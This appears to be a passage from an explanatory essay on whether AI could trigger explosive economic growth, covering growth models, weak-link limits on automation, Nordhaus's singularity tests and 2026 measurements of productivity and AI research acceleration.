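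Steady progress in capability can also change the economy suddenly. In Hansen and Prescott's model, factory methods improve at a constant rate for centuries, but nobody uses them until they become profitable. Barak makes a similar argument about AI. Suppose the share of tasks that take a person longer than time T is proportional to 1/T. Then each time the length of task that AI can handle doubles, the share of tasks left to people halves. If that length doubles every six months, AI goes from handling half of all tasks to 97% of them in two years, even though its progress on METR's graph is a straight line.

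Barak calls this extremely aggressive, because firms may take far longer to adopt a system than engineers take to build it. He also reproduces charts by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti which show that machines took over tasks slowly over the past 80 years, and that the rate was often falling.

### When output can buy more workers

Kremer's feedback bears more directly on AI than either of these arguments. More output stopped leading to more inventors when richer families started having fewer children. Tom Davidson argued in a 2021 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy that AI could restore this link. If an AI system can do a researcher's job, people can use output to add researchers as fast as they can build chips and power stations, without being limited by births.

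The valley example helps show who would gain. With α at one half, half of the valley's output goes to workers and half to landowners, so each of its 1,000 people earns $250 in wages and, if everyone owns the same amount of land, $250 in rent. Now suppose farmers can use machines that do any job a person can and cost $100 a year each. They keep adding machines until one more would add only $100 to output.

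| | AI workers | Wage | Rent per person | Income per head after paying for machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 0 | $250 | $250 | $500 |
| With AI workers at $100 | 5,250 | $100 | $625 | $725 |
| After technology doubles | 24,000 | $100 | $2,500 | $2,600 |

When technology doubles, the number of workers quadruples and the wage stays the same, exactly as in the Malthusian valley, but the added workers are now machines instead of people. Malthus's extra workers were also extra people to feed, whereas each machine costs $100 and the rest of the output goes to the valley's thousand people. Average income rises fivefold while wages fall by 60%.

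A family without land would live on $100. It might soon have less, because nobody can charge more for a job than it costs to have a machine do it equally well. Barak notes that the price of a given level of AI capability has been falling tenfold or more each year.

Wages fall here because the machines can do everything. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus 2017) simulates an economy in which machines are good but imperfect substitutes for people and land is not a limit. Machines become 10% more effective every year while the number of workers stays constant. Output growth becomes enormous after about 70 years, and owners of capital end up with almost all income. Yet by year 80 wages are growing by 200% a year, because total output grows faster than labour's share of it shrinks. So the direction of wages depends on whether the economy still needs people for something, and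 on whether the gains go to owners of land or another scarce resource.

### How much has to be automated

The valley's machines only farm. Growth can accelerate only if they also invent and if, as before, α(1−φ) is below 1, where φ describes how existing knowledge affects the search for more. But α now has to cover everything that people can't build more of, including land and, assuming the human population stays constant, any work that only people can do.

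The table uses Bloom and colleagues' φ of −2.1, which means that ideas quickly get harder to find. The other assumptions are that AI does all the research and that the number of AI workers grows at the same rate as output.

| Share of output paid to inputs that nobody can multiply | Output growth if technology improves by 1% a year | Change in the growth rate when output doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 61% faster |
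| 30% | 3.3% | 5% faster |
| 50% | 2% | 32% slower |

Growth explodes in the top row and fades in the bottom row, with the break-even point at about 32%. The American economy is now below the bottom row, because pay alone is about 53% of business output and people also still do much of the research.

The table gives a numerical example of Roodman's reply to the objection that ideas are getting harder to find. Ideas get harder to find in every row, but growth accelerates in the top row because each 1% improvement in technology supports 10% more inventors. The objection still applies if research depends on something scarce. Barak mentions experiments and observations of the physical world, which may take just as long no matter how many AI scientists there are.

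In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu gave three reasons to expect explosive growth, about ten times as fast as today's: an AI workforce would bring back increasing returns to scale, it could expand very quickly, and a burst of automation would raise output by itself. They also considered nine counterarguments, including regulation, physical bottlenecks and the difficulty of making AI do what people want, and thought that most were unlikely to be decisive. They found explosive growth plausible but were not confident that it would happen.

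People who find such growth plausible have since disagreed about where it would start. Writing for the research institute Epoch AI in 2025, Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued that most of AI's economic value will come from automating ordinary work throughout the economy, rather than from automating research. The same year, Daniel Eth and Davidson at Forethought, another research organisation, described a faster route in which AI systems that write better AI software could speed up their own improvement without new chips. This would require each doubling of total research effort to more than double the software's efficiency.

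Davidson's 2021 report is closer to Forethought's later view. As *A note on historical economic growth* describes it, most growth models imply explosive growth if AI automates both research and the production of goods, and automating research alone would probably be enough. Growth would start to pick up earlier if automation went faster than it has in the past. But while theories of growth all support fairly confident predictions about what would follow from full automation, they offer much less guidance on whether it will happen.

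### Tasks that resist automation

Suppose a researcher's job consists of many tasks, none of which can replace another, and AI takes over all but a share ρ of them. If AI does its tasks λ times as fast as a person, overall productivity is multiplied by

1 / (ρ + (1 − ρ)/λ)

If people still do 10% of a researcher's work and AI does the rest ten times as fast, the researcher gets about 5.3 times as much done. Even if AI were infinitely fast, the researcher would get only 10 times as much done. Barak takes this formula from the economist Benjamin Jones (not Charles Jones) and gives a similar limit for whole industries. Software is about 2% of the economy, so automating all of it would raise output by about 2%. Automating all cognitive work, which is 30% of the economy, would raise output by about 43%, or 3.6% a year if it took a decade.

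Charles Jones and Tonetti build their 2026 work on the same idea, which they call weak links. Production is like a chain, and strengthening one link does little while others are still weak. They cite computers as a warning from history. The share of income going to information technology rose somewhat in the 1990s and then fell, because computers became cheaper faster than people found new uses for them. This would explain why computing power grew by about 40% a year while income per head grew by 2%.

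Nordhaus found the same pattern in what Americans bought. In data on 89 kinds of goods and services since 1929, the ones whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share of spending. This shift has slowed growth only slightly, by about 0.1% a year, but explosive growth would need spending to shift toward those goods and services instead.

People who expect explosive growth reply that weak links limit how fast productivity can grow, but not how far. The limit of 10 in the example rises to 20 if people's share of the work falls to 5%. Barak thinks AI is more likely to take over 9% of the remaining tasks each year than 75%. But he calculates that once machines have taken over half of the tasks, any substantial rate could bring a productivity gain on the scale of the Industrial Revolution within another one or two decades.

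That reply assumes that the list of tasks stays the same. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo argue that innovation keeps creating new tasks at which people are better, so by the time AI has mastered the jobs of one decade, the next decade has different ones. Nordhaus doubts that this would hold for machines more intelligent than people, which could automate new tasks faster than anyone invents them. He points out that pilots' productivity doubles when an aircraft needs one pilot instead of two, but becomes infinite when it needs none. Acemoglu and Restrepo's argument seems right for every machine so far, while Nordhaus's seems right for a machine that could learn unfamiliar work better than people do.

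### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus also proposed a way to settle the question with data. He defined the singularity, a term computer scientists had used more loosely, as the moment when economic growth passes 20% a year. He then listed signs that should appear beforehand and checked for them in American data up to about 2015.

| Sign | Result |
|---|---|
| Capital can easily replace labour | Unclear |
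| Productivity growth is rising | No, it peaked in the 1950s |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Yes, slowly |
| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | No |
| Information technology is a rising share of capital | Yes, slowly |
| Bad measurement is hiding fast growth | No |

His last test looked at industries outside information technology. If they were using far better computers and software than the statistics recorded, their productivity should have been rising faster than the recorded inputs could explain, and it wasn't. He concluded that the singularity was not near. Extending the two trends that did point toward it put it about a century away.

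That date is less informative than the rest, because Nordhaus got it by extending trends at their recent pace, and the hypothesis is that the pace will increase. His measures of how easily machines replace people also describe past machines. They are useful for showing that an explosion hasn't begun, but they can't show how AI that does a whole job would change the economy.

Two of the tests now look a little more favourable to the singularity. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), workers received 52.7% of American business output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. If everything else is counted as capital's share, capital received about 47%. If that share rose by 0.47 percentage points a year, as Nordhaus projected, it would reach 80% in the mid-2090s, and 80% is the level at which growth took off in his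 simulation. He warned that housing and measurement problems may explain a good part of the earlier rise in capital's share.

American labour productivity has grown by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019. That is clearly faster than the 1.5% of the previous business cycle, but about the same as the 2.2% average since 1947.

### What measurements show in late 2026

Mutikani (2026), in *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*, reports that US productivity grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the latest quarter and output at 4.3%, with few new jobs. But the first estimate of productivity growth, a few weeks earlier, was 3.6%, and productivity rose 2.4% over the whole year. Manufacturing productivity fell slightly over the same year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Output growth of 4.3% is fast for the United States but far below the 20 or 30% that people mean by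 explosive growth.

Measures of AI itself have moved much more. In November 2026 OpenAI published how well 13 of its models predict text from its own code before any further training. This is measured by pretraining loss, where lower is better. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

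If AI systems doing research had caused this steep section, it could be the start of a version of Kremer's loop that includes machines. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong commenter gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation: OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up this stage of training, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated human research at once. In that case, the steep section shows a company catching up, and it should flatten. gw presents this as the default hypothesis, which is reasonable because a single company's data aren't enough to distinguish a faster trend from a delayed one.

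Pretraining loss also captures only part of what makes a model useful. Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the loss leaves out the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Broader measures have not shown the same break. METR's tentative explanation for the difference, reported in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), is that models differ in how much they gain from writing out longer answers.

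The broader measures had earlier breaks. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist argues that the pace of progress roughly doubled only once at each company, at OpenAI in 2024 and at Anthropic in late 2025. We would see this pattern if the two companies adopted the same new training method at different times. A feedback loop should instead produce repeated speed-ups, and it is probably too early to tell whether it will.

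Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole, although AI is automating some parts of the work. METR had unusual access to Anthropic, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had to leave out most of the evidence its staff found most informative, because Anthropic considered it confidential. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible readings, and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to put it together.

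We would expect Google's finding if the weak-link model is right. AI can do some parts of research very fast, but the whole project speeds up far less because people still do the rest. We would also expect it if AI were not that useful for research. *When AI Builds AI*, a report by Newman, Khan and colleagues on a July 2025 workshop, describes this same division among experts. Some see automated research as the beginning of a rapid acceleration, while others see it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

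Evidence about whole jobs is more limited. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the models could not yet automate the institute. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

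### Could progress stay hidden again?

AI capability has advanced faster than income per head in the past few years, but this resembles the world before 1800 only superficially.

In the Malthusian era, farmers used better ploughs, so the progress showed up in total output and population. Much of AI's new capability may not be producing anything yet, either because firms haven't adopted it or because it speeds up only one step in a process that still depends on a person. The progress would then be missing from total output as well as from income per person, and there are no population figures to check instead. The closest equivalent is the number of chips in use, but that measures what companies have spent on AI, not what they got for it. The threshing machine is a better precedent than the Malthusian plough, because it existed for decades before most farmers had one.

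The statistics may also miss some of the gains, as they did with songs and letters, because a free service that people enjoy adds little to measured output. Nordhaus's last test suggests that no broad boom was going unmeasured before 2015. Nobody has published a comparable check for the AI systems of 2026.

The other difference is how long the gap can last. Population growth could keep incomes flat for thousands of years because it used up each gain, which a bottleneck doesn't do. If AI can already do nine tenths of a job, that ability is still there when somebody automates the last tenth.

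By the formula for weak links, if AI does its share of the work almost instantly, cutting people's share from 50% to 45% raises productivity by 11%, while cutting it from 10% to 5% doubles productivity. An economy in which AI took over tasks at a steady pace could therefore have years of unremarkable growth and then very rapid growth, without any sudden advance in the technology.
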